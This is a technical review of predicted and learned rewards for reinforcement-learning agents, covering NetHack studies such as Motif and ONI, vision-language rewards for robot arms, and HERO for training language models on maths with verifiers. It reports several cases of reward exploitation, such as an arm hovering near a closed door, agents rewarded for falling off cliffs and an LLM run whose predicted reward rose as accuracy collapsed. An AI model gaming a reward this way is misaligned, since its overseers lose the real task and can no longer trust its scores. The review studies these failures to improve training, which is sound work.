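A single predicted reward works much worse when the goal is farther away. In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) tested agents on reaching three places in *NetHack*. The Gnomish Mines are a side branch entered by a staircase on one of levels 2 to 4. Minetown is a settlement inside the Mines, and Delphi is the oracle's home, on one of levels 5 to 9 of the main dungeon.

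MaestroMotif splits the problem into five skills: exploring a level, going down, going up, trading with shopkeepers and using altars. Each skill has its own predictor, trained the same way as Motif's. A language model writes a program that determines which skill to use and when. The table shows success rates averaged over nine seeds.

| Destination | Task reward plus game score | Motif, one predicted reward | MaestroMotif, five skills |
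|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 3.2% | 9% | 46% |
| Delphi | 0% | 2% | 29% |
| Minetown | 0% | 0% | 7.2% |

Motif trained separately for each destination, while MaestroMotif trained its skills once and combined them without further training. Motif failed completely on three tasks that required a sequence of goals, such as gaining experience, selling an item and then surviving for 300 more steps. MaestroMotif succeeded on these tasks 7% to 25% of the time.

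Motif's 2% at Delphi is far below its 30% on the original oracle task. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the prompts differed and the later Motif agents received no task reward. Still, one would expect such a gap if the exploit accounted for much of the earlier success.

The skill experiments also suggest why one reward wasn't enough. When Klissarov and colleagues trained each skill in separate episodes, most failed to maximise even their own predicted reward. A reward for trading with a shopkeeper is itself sparse until the agent can survive long enough to find a shop. When the skills alternated within an episode, the easier ones took the agent to places where it could practise the harder ones.

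### The head start in Motif's data

Motif's results on the sparse tasks overstate what it can do from scratch. The predictor's data came from agents trained on the game's score for a billion steps, which Motif's learning curves don't include. If the agent then trains for two billion steps, as in later comparisons, the whole process takes at least three billion steps.

The score also affects which events appear in the data. An agent rewarded only with 50 at the goal would probably stay near the start, so its messages would include few events from deeper in the dungeon. The game's score rewards reaching new levels, which is close to what the staircase tasks require. Motif therefore benefited indirectly from a dense reward that the comparison agents never had on those tasks.

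In the first column of results in the MaestroMotif table, the comparison agent also received the score, but Motif still did better at the Gnomish Mines and Delphi. Access to the score alone therefore doesn't explain Motif's lead, at least on those two tasks. Klissarov and colleagues found that Motif lost little performance on the score task when they removed every comparison involving an episode with more than 700 points. The predictor doesn't seem to need data from the best games, although the remaining data came from agents that were learning from the score.

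ONI tests this more directly, because it labels only messages from the agent's own training. Zheng and colleagues ran each method for two billion steps with five seeds on the score task, the two deeper staircase tasks and the oracle task. An agent trained on the task reward alone again failed completely on all three sparse tasks. ONI's classifier version matched Motif on every task except the oracle, where it still performed well. In a separate test without environment reward, it beat Motif on three of four measures of progress (experience level, dungeon level, gold and locations visited).

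ONI's results show that an agent can make similar progress on the deeper staircases without Motif's head start. Five seeds may be too few to detect a modest difference between the methods, but they are enough to distinguish these agents from one that never succeeds.

Zheng and colleagues also tested ONI with only 1% of the labels on the oracle task. The lookup table's performance dropped sharply, while the classifier's stayed about the same. Being able to score unlabelled messages therefore matters more when labels are scarce than it did in the main comparison.

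The classifier and the lookup table did better on sparse tasks with mixing weights of 0.4 and 0.5 than with 0.1, while the lower weight was better on the score task. The weight may be hard to tune on a new sparse task, because runs with no successes don't show which setting is better.

ONI removes the need for a dense reward and an existing dataset, but it too relies on a good deal of prior knowledge. *NetHack* supplies the captions, and Llama 3.1 already encodes some knowledge of the game. The prompt for the classifier and the lookup table repeats Motif's hints about good play and adds worked examples of helpful messages.

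### The count and the predictor's judgement

Motif and ONI both use an episodic count to shrink the reward for repeated messages. This count is itself a novelty bonus, so some of the gain may come from it rather than from the language model's judgement.

Klissarov and colleagues tested this by replacing every score with 1. With the count still in place, an agent's total reward would be at most about 1.2 times the number of distinct messages it saw. Agents trained on this flat reward made no meaningful progress on the oracle task and were not competitive with Motif overall. But on the level 4 staircase, some rival methods did improve when given the task reward as well. The flat reward was probably among them, since RND had failed there and the two other novelty bonuses tested, E3B and NovelD, showed no benefit over RND.

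An agent that seeks new messages for a flat reward also benefits from the judgement of *NetHack*'s designers, even without a language model. The designers chose which events deserve a message, and many of those events matter for play.

Zheng and colleagues tested a cheaper kind of judgement. Their rival method, adapted from an earlier system called ELLM, converts each word into a vector and adds up the vectors for a message and for a written goal. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two sums, divided by the same count:

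r_pred = cos(v_message, v_goal) / N³

This bag-of-words method ignores word order and needs no language model, yet it matched or nearly matched Motif and ONI on the standard tasks. Without the count, it had no success on any of the three sparse tasks.

| Source of the scores | Episodic count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Language model (Motif) | Yes | Strong on score and sparse tasks |
| Language model (Motif) | No | Endless loops on the score task |
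| Same score for every message | Yes | No meaningful progress on the oracle task |
| Bag of words | Yes | Close to Motif and ONI |
| Bag of words | No | 0% success on the three sparse tasks |

The count was essential for both kinds of score. The flat reward's failure on the oracle task suggests some judgement of relevance matters too, but the bag-of-words results suggest a crude one can be enough for these tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because the flat reward and the bag-of-words method come from different studies that used different versions of the environment.

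The language model's labels matter more when the goal is specific. Zheng and colleagues gave agents two opposite goals, collecting gold without killing monsters and killing monsters without collecting gold. Short versions of these goals can use exactly the same words, which makes the sums of their word vectors identical. The actual descriptions were longer, but the two bag-of-words agents still behaved almost identically. With ONI's lookup table of language-model labels, one agent concentrated on gold and the other on fighting.

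Klissarov and colleagues had found something similar by changing only Motif's prompt. Over five seeds, asking for gold increased the gold collected by 106%, asking for combat increased kills by 150%, and asking for descent increased the dungeon level reached by 17%. The count worked the same way each time, so the differences came from the scores.

*SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) found that predicted reward also needed a novelty signal when the observations were images. The system has GPT-4 judge which screenshots are more interesting, then trains a predictor on those choices. Because images provide no messages to count, SENSEI adds the Plan2Explore novelty bonus, which LAMP also used. It also uses this bonus to gather its first screenshots, so data collection needs no task reward.

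SENSEI was tested with ten seeds on two tasks in MiniHack, a set of smaller challenges built on *NetHack*. The agent had to fetch a key and use it to unlock a door in one task and open a chest in the other. While exploring without a task reward, SENSEI completed both tasks more often than Plan2Explore alone. With the predicted reward alone, the agent often carried the key to the chest and then stayed there. Standing by the chest earned a high reward, while opening it would have ended the episode.

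The exploration also made later learning faster. After 500,000 steps, Sancaktar and colleagues kept the agent's learned model of the environment and trained a new policy on the task reward. This policy learned both tasks faster than one trained from scratch with the same algorithm or one that reused a model from Plan2Explore. PPO needed more than 20 million steps to solve the locked-door task reliably, and the researchers estimated SENSEI's advantage over it at roughly a factor of 100.

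That factor implies about 200,000 steps for SENSEI, which leaves out the 500,000 steps of exploration and another 500,000 for collecting the screenshots. Including them reduces the advantage to a factor of about 20. Some of that advantage also comes from SENSEI learning a model of the environment, which PPO doesn't do, so the comparison with the same algorithm trained from scratch is a better test of the predictor.

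### The size of the labelling model

The evidence on larger language models is mixed. Klissarov and colleagues trained Motif predictors on labels from Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Larger models led to higher success rates on the level 3 staircase, and the 70B model's labels led agents to the oracle much more consistently than the smaller models' labels did. The oracle result is weaker evidence that the 70B model gave better labels, because reaching the oracle by hallucination also counted as success.

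Zheng and colleagues later reran Motif with the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 and found no significant difference on the score or oracle tasks. They suggest the smaller model is good enough to judge these messages. The newer 8B model may know enough about the early game for this task. However, they used only five seeds and left out the level 3 staircase, so the larger model could still have a modest benefit.

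A labeller needs some knowledge of the game. When Klissarov and colleagues asked FLAN-T5 XXL, an older language model, about *NetHack*, it described the game as a first-person shooter. Labels from Llama 2 70B produced a useful reward even when the prompt gave no hints about good play, but adding a sentence of hints significantly improved the score.

For the more specialised rewards in MaestroMotif, Klissarov and colleagues found that messages alone didn't give even Llama 3.1 70B enough context to distinguish the skills. They added the player's dungeon level and experience level, and showed the model how the game had changed over the previous 100 steps.

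## Which errors in the predictor slow exploration instead of speeding it?

To speed exploration, a predictor has to score the next reachable step higher than the current one along some path to success. The exact scores matter less. A predictor can fail through false positives, which reward behaviour that makes no progress, or false negatives, which give no reward to behaviour that does. A single false positive usually does more harm than a single false negative.

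### A five-state example

Suppose five states lie in a row. The agent starts in state 1, and the task gives a reward of 1 when it reaches state 5. At each step the agent moves one state left or right (in state 1, a left move leaves it where it is). It picks the neighbour with the higher score, except in 10% of steps and whenever the scores tie, when it picks at random. The last column uses 1% random steps instead of 10%.

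| Predictor | Scores of states 1 to 5 | Average steps to goal, 10% random | 1% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Inaccurate, but in the right order | 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.9, 1 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| False negative in state 3 | 0, 0.25, 0, 0.75, 1 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| No predictor | 0 everywhere | 20 | 20 |
| False positive in state 2 | 0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 46 | 406 |

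With the false negative, both neighbours of state 2 score 0, so the agent sometimes turns back, but it soon wanders into state 3 and moves on from there to the higher score in state 4. The false positive creates a local optimum at state 2. From state 3, the agent goes back to state 2, which scores 0.9, instead of on to state 4, which scores 0.75. It moves back and forth between states 2 and 3 until a random move takes it further. This is slower than having no predictor, and the delay grows as the agent becomes less random, which normally happens during training.

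A real agent adds up rewards over many steps instead of comparing neighbouring states, but it would get stuck in the same way. Moving back and forth between states 2 and 3 earns 1.4 every two steps, while moving between states 3 and 4 earns 1.25. Until the agent has reached state 5, it has no reason to stay near state 4. With the false negative, the pair of states nearest the goal gives the most reward, so an agent that crosses the gap once by chance can learn to cross it on purpose.

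The size of an error matters only if it changes the order of the states' scores. Any score below 0.75 in state 2 would have left the agent's path unchanged. But wide gaps can be as bad as false positives. If state 4 also scored 0, state 2 would become a small peak, and the average at 10% randomness would rise to 87 steps. Giving each score as a reward only once per episode stops such a peak from attracting the agent. It also weakens the effect of false positives, though experiments show that they can still do serious damage.

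### Vision-language rewards against a novelty bonus

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests predictors built from vision-language models, which convert images and sentences into vectors. The predicted reward is the cosine similarity between the vector for the agent's behaviour and the vector for a written instruction, which is high when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The agent works through a list of instructions, moving to the next one after collecting enough reward for the current one.

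The study used three environments with sparse rewards:

- *Montezuma's Revenge*, with 97 instructions that the researchers annotated by hand
- Minigrid's "Go To Seq", where the agent crosses a grid of nine small rooms and touches at least three objects in the right order
- Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to *Minecraft*, with instructions that lead to mining a diamond

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned both predictors, Pixl2R and ELLM−, on expert play and compared them with DEIR, a novelty bonus. Pixl2R scored only the latest image, while ELLM− scored changes over a stretch of the agent's behaviour. BiMI is the modified reward that Huang and colleagues proposed. All agents used PPO and trained for a million frames, or eight million in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The table shows the geometric mean of success rates on the sub-tasks, so higher is better.

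| Added reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM− | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R + DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM− + DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| ELLM− with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI + DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
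| ELLM− with BiMI + DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Without BiMI, neither predictor beat the plain PPO agent in any environment, and both did much worse than DEIR. Adding a predictor to DEIR barely helped in *Montezuma's Revenge* and lowered the score sharply in the other two games. In Crafter, part of the loss came from the fixed list of instructions rather than from noise, because the list didn't cover events such as a zombie attack.

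Huang and colleagues traced many of the errors to cosine similarity. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words, so their vectors can be close even though the results differ. The measure is also insensitive to order and completeness. When they reversed a video, put "do not" in front of an instruction, swapped two sub-tasks or cut one off, the predictors still gave high scores. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents received reward for falling off cliffs.

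In Crafter, about 98% of the successes that the predictors reported on the held-out test set were real, but the agents still did worse than plain PPO. The test pairs came from expert play, which leaves out many of the situations a learning agent gets into.

This helps explain why Motif did so much better in *NetHack*. A game message normally appears only when the event has happened, so Motif's predictor could overvalue an event but would rarely reward one that hadn't occurred. A predictor that works from images has to estimate both whether an event happened and how much it is worth. Better labels alone may not remove the problem, since Atari agents trained on human feedback have also become stuck in repetitive behaviour.

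### Controlled false positives and false negatives

Huang and colleagues tested false negatives and false positives separately by replacing Pixl2R with an oracle that used the game's internal state. One version left out the reward for x% of the sub-goal states. The other rewarded every sub-goal but also gave a one-off reward of 0.1 at locations covering x% of the map. The false positives reduced the final score more.

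The comparison favours that result to some extent, because a map has many more locations than sub-goals. With 10 sub-goals and 1,000 locations, for example, an x of 10 would remove one correct reward and add 100 false ones. But the imbalance is realistic, because most states aren't sub-goals, so a real predictor has many more chances to produce a false positive than a false negative.

Another experiment used a three-room task in *Montezuma's Revenge* in which the agent had to leave through a particular door. The simulated predictors again had access to the game's internal state. The area under the reward curve is larger when an agent earns more reward or earns it sooner.

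| Agent | Area under reward curve | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | All runs failed | 0% |
| PPO + perfect predictor | 0.287 | 100% |
| PPO + RND | 0.550 | 100% |
| PPO + RND + perfect predictor | 0.608 | 100% |
| PPO + RND + reward for near misses | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| PPO + RND + reward for sub-goals in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

The near-miss predictor gave a small reward anywhere within a set distance of a sub-goal. An agent could pass close enough to collect it while falling off a cliff, and agents trained with this predictor visited dead ends more often. The predictor that ignored the order of instructions was the most harmful. Its agents kept pursuing the reward for the last instruction, "walk left to the door", without first getting the key that opens the door. Completing every sub-task would still have earned the highest total reward, but most runs never did so, even with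 RND's novelty bonus.

Huang and colleagues point out that PPO with RND alone is equivalent to having a predictor that returns only false negatives. This setup succeeded every time, so in this task having no predicted reward was better than having either kind of false positive.

With the perfect predictor, PPO went from complete failure to complete success, but it learned more slowly than RND. The instructions led the agent down a ladder and over a conveyor belt, while the RND agent found it could jump straight to a rope. A predictor that makes no errors by its own standard can therefore still slow exploration if it rewards only one route and a shorter one exists. Adding the perfect predictor to RND raised the area from 0.550 to 0.608, an increase smaller than the spread between runs.

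### Why overestimates do more harm

Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason, based on earlier work on heuristic-guided reinforcement learning. They treat the predictor as a function h(s) that estimates the best return available from state s, written V*(s). The loss in performance has two parts: regret, which comes from imperfect learning, and bias, which comes from the heuristic. Leaving out a constant factor, the bias is at most A + B:

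- A is the expected discounted sum of V*(s) − h(s) along the path of the best policy
- B is the expected discounted sum of h(s) − Ṽ*(s) along the agent's own path

Here Ṽ* is the best return available once the training system has added the heuristic reward.

An underestimate increases A, but only in states that the best policy visits. In a task with no negative rewards, the worst underestimate is h = 0 everywhere, which is the same as having no predictor. An overestimate increases B in states that the agent visits. Because the agent learns to visit states with high predicted reward, it can keep encountering overestimates, and more often as it trains. If the heuristic is pessimistic, which roughly means that it never predicts more reward than the agent can get, B is never positive.

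This is an upper bound, so it doesn't show that every false positive will cause a large loss. The proof also assumes that specific states mark the completion of each instruction. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous justification for applying it to predictors such as ELLM−, which score a stretch of behaviour.

### Paying less often

BiMI, short for binary mutual information, accepts more false negatives in return for fewer false positives. Motif's cut at the median makes a similar trade. BiMI's reward is:

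r_pred = max(1[p ≥ q] − f, 0)

The term p is the similarity score for the current instruction, and q is a threshold. The bracket equals 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. Huang and colleagues set q from examples of correctly completed instructions, aiming to recognise at least 90% of them. The frequency f is the fraction of steps in the previous round of training at which the instruction appeared fulfilled. The agent receives the reward once and then moves on to the next instruction.

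Suppose the predictor marks "climb down the ladder" as fulfilled in 5% of steps. The reward for fulfilling it is then 0.95. If the predictor instead marks it as fulfilled in 90% of steps, including many where the agent is doing something else, the reward falls to 0.1 and the instruction has little influence on training.

Averaged over the three environments, BiMI improved Pixl2R by 67% and ELLM− by 22%. The novelty bonus DEIR is a harder baseline to beat than these noisy predictors, and BiMI alone didn't beat it in any environment. Combined with DEIR, BiMI scored 53% to 60% higher than DEIR alone in *Montezuma's Revenge*, about the same in Minigrid, and much lower in Crafter.

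The gain in *Montezuma's Revenge* suggests that rare but fairly reliable rewards combine well with a novelty bonus. The bonus, DEIR, gives the agent a reason to keep exploring between those rewards, whereas a continuous stream of false positives would draw it elsewhere. In Crafter, the frequency penalty did harm because a player has to repeat useful actions such as drinking water. Without the penalty, the binary reward slightly improved both predictors.

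### An arm that stops near the door

Robot manipulation has similar problems. A vision-language model scores each camera image against an instruction such as "press a button from the top", and the training system adds the score to a reward of 1 for success. *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on ten simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. It mainly used LIV, a vision-language model designed for robotics, as the predictor, with a mixing weight of 0.05, and trained the agent with soft actor-critic (SAC).

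The unmodified score lowered the average success rate from 37% to 28%. In the door-opening task, the arm never opened the door. It moved to where the gripper would be once the door was open, without touching the handle, and stayed there because the model rated that position as roughly right. SAC without the predictor opened the door in half of its evaluations.

FuRL combines two remedies. The first, reward alignment, leaves the vision-language model frozen and trains two small networks that adjust its text and image vectors. Their training uses a ranking loss on pairs of images, where a should score higher than b:

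loss = max(0, r(b) − r(a) + δ)

The loss is zero only if a outscores b by at least the margin δ. If a scores 0.35, b scores 0.30 and the margin is 0.25, the loss is 0.20. FuRL chooses the pairs as follows:

- Before any success, an image closer to a picture of the goal should outscore one farther away. The model's image vectors determine the distance.
- After the first success, an image from a successful attempt should outscore one from a failed attempt.
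- Within a successful attempt, a later image should outscore an earlier one.

Ranking images from failed attempts below images from successful ones can create false negatives, because a failed attempt may include some useful steps. These errors are usually less harmful than false positives if the gaps they leave in the reward are narrow.

Most of this correction depends on the first success, which a misleading score can prevent. FuRL therefore adds a relay between two policies. One trains on the task reward plus the predicted reward, and the other on the task reward alone. At the start of each episode, the system randomly picks how many steps each turn lasts, and the policies then take turns controlling the arm. Both learn from the same store of experience.

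Nothing keeps the second policy at a false peak. Until the first success, it probably moves the arm almost at random, but that can be enough to get the arm away from the peak. The guided policy then resumes from the new position. Once the system has collected 2,500 samples from successful attempts, it switches off the relay and uses only the guided policy.

The table shows success rates over five random seeds.

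| Task | SAC, task reward only | Raw LIV score added | Raw score with relay | FuRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 60% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Open a window | 80% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Open a door | 50% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Press a button from above | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Push an object | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick and place | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insert a peg | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
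| Average of all ten tasks | 37% | 28% | 54% | 76% |

Adding only the relay nearly doubled the raw score's average, which suggests that local optima caused much of the failure. Alignment accounts for the rest of the gain. FuRL also uses a goal image that SAC doesn't receive, but a version without the image still averaged 70%. The difference between FuRL and SAC was smaller when the goal position changed every episode, with FuRL averaging 64.6% and SAC 49.8%.

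The damage from a raw score depends on the model. With CLIP, a general-purpose vision-language model, the raw score neither helped nor hurt, averaging 38%. Fu and colleagues found that larger mixing weights usually performed poorly, because the inaccurate score then distracts the agent from the task reward.

No method solved pick and place or peg insertion. Both require the arm to grasp an object before moving it, so comparing each image with a single final goal gives little guidance on what to do first.

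### Scores that fall as the arm gets closer

*MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined how vision-language scores change along a correct trajectory. While a robot arm moved to press a button, the score fluctuated and often fell as the arm got closer. An agent following this score would meet false peaks all along the correct path.

One cause of error is the camera's viewpoint. When Zhou and colleagues compared image vectors from five tasks and three viewpoints, the vectors grouped by viewpoint instead of by task. Another cause is the cosine formula, which divides by the length of the whole image vector. If an irrelevant part of the vector grows, for instance because of background clutter, the score can drop even though the task-related part has improved.

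MARVL first fine-tunes the image model on 500 simulated images taken from several viewpoints. One encoder learns to represent the scene, another learns the viewpoint, and a decoder learns to rebuild images from mixed pairs of their outputs. The reward uses only the scene encoder.

MARVL also splits each task into stages, each with its own instruction and target image. Within a stage, it draws a line from the vector of the starting image to that of the target image. It keeps movement along this line and shrinks movement in every other direction, to a fifth of its size at the published setting. If the image vector has moved 3 units along the line and 4 units sideways, these count as 3 and 0.8. This assumes that movement along the line tends to increase with real progress, which is more plausible over a short stage than over a whole task.

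Finally, MARVL filters out low scores. It records the scores from the first 10,000 steps and sets a threshold θ that 97% of them fall below. For a later score s, the reward is:

r_pred = 1 / (1 + exp(−100·(s − θ)))

The agent receives a reward of about 0.01 for a score 0.05 below the threshold and about 0.99 for a score 0.05 above it. It therefore receives almost no reward for behaviour that looks no better than its early movements.

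Zhou and colleagues report success rates as learning curves over five seeds, without final figures. On eight Meta-World tasks, MARVL learned faster and succeeded more often than FuRL. It matched the benchmark's hand-written dense reward on pressing a button and closing a window, and beat it on pushing and opening a door. It also did much better than agents trained on the sparse reward alone when the researchers replaced SAC with another learning algorithm, TD3.

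Removing either the stages or the projection slowed learning but didn't prevent eventual success. Removing the threshold made performance collapse on the button task, which fits the evidence that false positives are the more serious error. The stages require target images, which the researchers collected by hand. Images from a generative model also worked, though results varied more between runs.

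### Checking for unfamiliar observations

A predictor trained on successful demonstrations may give arbitrary scores to situations absent from them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) address this in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* with STDR, a system that reduces the reward when an observation looks unfamiliar.

STDR learns from 30 expert demonstrations per task. A vision-language model divides each video into K stages, and two networks learn to recognise the current stage k (counting from 0) and the progress p within it, from 0 to 1. Before success, the reward is:

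r_pred = k/K + p/K

On success, the reward is 1. In a four-stage task, an agent halfway through the third stage receives 2/4 + 0.5/4 = 0.625.

Two checks can lower this reward. The stage check uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error indicates that recent observations differ from the demonstrations, and if the error exceeds a threshold, STDR resets k to 0. The progress check measures how far the image's features lie from those in the demonstrations. As this distance grows, STDR relies less on the network's estimate of p and more on the progress recorded for the most similar expert images. Beyond a second threshold, it sets p to 0. If both the error and the distance exceed their thresholds, the reward in the example falls from 0.625 to 0.

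STDR withholds reward from behavior it marks as unfamiliar, which replaces possible false positives with false negatives. If an agent found a good shortcut that no expert had used, like the jump to the rope in *Montezuma's Revenge*, STDR could therefore give it no reward until the task succeeded.

An image can also look familiar when the robot has failed in a small but important way. The gripper takes up little of the picture, so STDR uses a separate network to confirm a stable grasp before the stage can advance. Without this network, the agent often moved an empty gripper to the target or dropped the object on the way.

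Yang and colleagues report results for three tasks from ManiSkill, a robot simulator. They tested the best saved version of each agent over 50 episodes.

| Task | Sparse reward only | LIV score | STDR | Hand-written dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull a cube | 0% | 5.1% | 95.9% | 95.5% |
| Push a cube | 0% | 3.4% | 94.3% | 93.1% |
| Pick up a cube | 1.0% | 0% | 63.2% | 96.1% |

STDR greatly improves results on tasks where sparse-reward agents almost never succeed, but it still performs much worse than the hand-written reward on picking up the cube. None of the published ablations removes only the familiarity checks, so the experiments don't show how much those checks contribute.

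Yang and colleagues also scored recordings of a physical robot. When the robot dropped an object, STDR's reward stayed low, while LIV and a similar model called VIP kept giving positive feedback. They didn't use these rewards to train a policy on the robot.

### General-purpose reward models

STDR needs new demonstrations for every task. *RoboReward* (2026) and *Large Reward Models* (2026) instead aim to provide reward models that work across many robot tasks. *RoboReward* tested 22 vision-language models on recordings of real robots with human-checked labels. An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to judge robot behaviour had the best overall accuracy, ahead of much larger general-purpose models. Accuracy varied widely between robots and scenes.

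Models that were more accurate in this test also led to better reinforcement learning, both in simulation and on real robots, and even small reward errors could noticeably affect how much a policy improved. This seems to conflict with the Crafter result, where high precision on a test set didn't help the agent. The test data may explain the difference. Huang and colleagues tested their predictors on expert play, while the robot recordings may have been closer to a learning agent's behavior, including its failures.

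## Does it help when language models are rewarded only for correct answers?

Predicted reward can help, but the gains are mostly a few percentage points, and adding step-by-step scores without limits has made a model much worse. The setting resembles the corridor, with the language model as the agent and each token it writes (a word or part of one) as an action. A solution may run to thousands of tokens before a verifier checks the final answer and returns 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. A solution whose only mistake is in the last line gets the same 0 as nonsense.

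A language model can already solve some problems some of the time when training starts, unlike the corridor agent, which starts by acting at random. So the verifier's reward is sparse on hard problems and fairly frequent on easy ones.

### Eight wrong answers

A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same problem and compares each with the group's average:

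advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight answers is right, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the right answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the verifier's reward produces no gradient.

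When a model solves a problem 10% of the time, all eight answers in a group of eight are wrong 43% of the time, rising to 92% at a success rate of 1%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run on a task far beyond the model's ability, in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps.

A predictor can restore the gradient by scoring the wrong answers differently. Take a problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, which asks how many pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The expression factorises into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives one family of 67 solutions and another of 51. Both contain (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. Suppose the model gives eight wrong answers and a predictor scores them as follows:

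| Answer | Mistake | Predicted score | Advantage, verifier only | Advantage, predicted score added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | Counts (0, 0) twice | 4.0 | 0 | +2.04 |
| 116 | Leaves out (0, 0) | 2.5 | 0 | +0.82 |
| 67 | Finds only the first family | 2.0 | 0 | +0.41 |
| 51 | Finds only the second family | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Four others | No useful steps | 1.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0 | −0.41, −0.82, −0.82, −1.22 |

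The model now learns to factorise the expression and count both families, which brings it closer to 117. But training pushes the model most strongly towards 118, the most plausible wrong answer. If it starts giving 118 every time, it may never produce the 117 that would let the verifier correct it.

A small mixing weight doesn't reduce this risk in standard GRPO. The algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so multiplying every score in the table by 0.01 leaves the advantages unchanged. The top wrong answer is therefore reinforced almost as strongly as a lone right answer would be. In versions that skip this division, the advantages are proportional to the weight.

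### Keeping scores below the verdict

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, introduced HERO, which prevents predicted scores from overruling the verifier. It sorts a group's answers by verdict and rescales the scores s separately within each set:

- wrong answers: r = −α + 2α·(s − min) / (max − min)
- right answers: r = (1 − α) + 2α·(s − min) / (max − min)

Here min and max are the lowest and highest scores in that set. With α = 0.05, wrong answers receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 and right answers between 0.95 and 1.05, so every right answer ranks well above every wrong one.

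This protection works only in groups that contain a right answer. If one answer in eight is right, a reward gap of 0.1 between the best and worst wrong answers is about 0.3 standard deviations. In the all-wrong group above, the same gap grows to 3.3 standard deviations if the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation.

HERO also weights each problem by the standard deviation σ of its predicted scores, compared with a running average σ̄:

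w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + exp(−k·(σ − σ̄)))

With the main text's settings of 0.5, 2 and k = 5, a problem with average variation gets a weight of 1.25. The rescaling stretches even trivial differences between scores to the full width of the band, so the weight reduces the influence of problems with a low σ, where the predictor hardly distinguishes the answers. The published formula multiplies the reward by w, but in standard GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel any factor shared by the whole group. The weight has to be applied to the advantages to have an effect there.

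Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, on three sets of 2,000 mathematics problems. The predictor was AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. "Hard to verify" means that the verifier can fail because of the answer's format, for example when solutions are listed in a different order. The table shows average accuracy in percent. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 48.2 on the easy-to-verify tests and 47.1 on the hard-to-verify ones.

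| Training problems | Tests | Predictor only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Easy to verify | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to verify | Hard to verify | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Easy to verify | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to verify | Hard to verify | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to verify | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to verify | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

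HERO had the highest average in every row, and also with a second model, OctoThinker-8B. When trained on hard-to-verify problems with the verifier alone, the model scored slightly below its starting point on the easy-to-verify tests. Most of HERO's lead there came from using a predictor, since training with the predictor alone reached 55.1.

The predictor-only results call for some caution. In a separate analysis of training on hard-to-verify problems, accuracy on one benchmark fell from about 75% at step 50 to under 20% at step 100 while the predicted reward kept rising. The figures in the table must come from checkpoints or runs that avoided this collapse.

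Tao and colleagues also tested the plain composite reward, without separate bands. The best of three weights averaged 58.7 on the easy-to-verify tests, about the same as the verifier alone. The separate bands therefore seem to account for most of HERO's gain. The other ablations, all with easy-to-verify training problems, point the same way:

- Grading only the wrong answers raised the easy-to-verify average from 59.4 to 61.4, and contributed more than grading only the right ones.
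- Weighting by variance raised it from 60.8 to 62.0.
- Narrow bands (α = 0.05) worked best on easy-to-verify problems, while mixed problems benefited from 0.1 or 0.2.
- A 72-billion-parameter predictor scored 62.8, compared with 62.0 for the 7-billion-parameter one, and did slightly worse on a hard-to-verify benchmark.

It is less clear why grading wrong answers works. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the predictor usually ranked the right ones higher, although in about 14% of these groups it did little better than chance. That test doesn't measure whether the predictor ranks wrong answers higher when they are closer to a correct solution.

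### Scoring each step

HERO gives one score to a whole solution. A process reward model scores each reasoning step, so it can credit a good first half even if the second half fails. An outcome reward model predicts whether the final answer is right.

People can label the steps of a solution by hand, but this is expensive. Automatic labelling has a language model complete the solution several times from a given step. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) sampled eight completions and labelled the step correct if any reached the right answer. A useless step can pass this test if the model can still reach the right answer after it.

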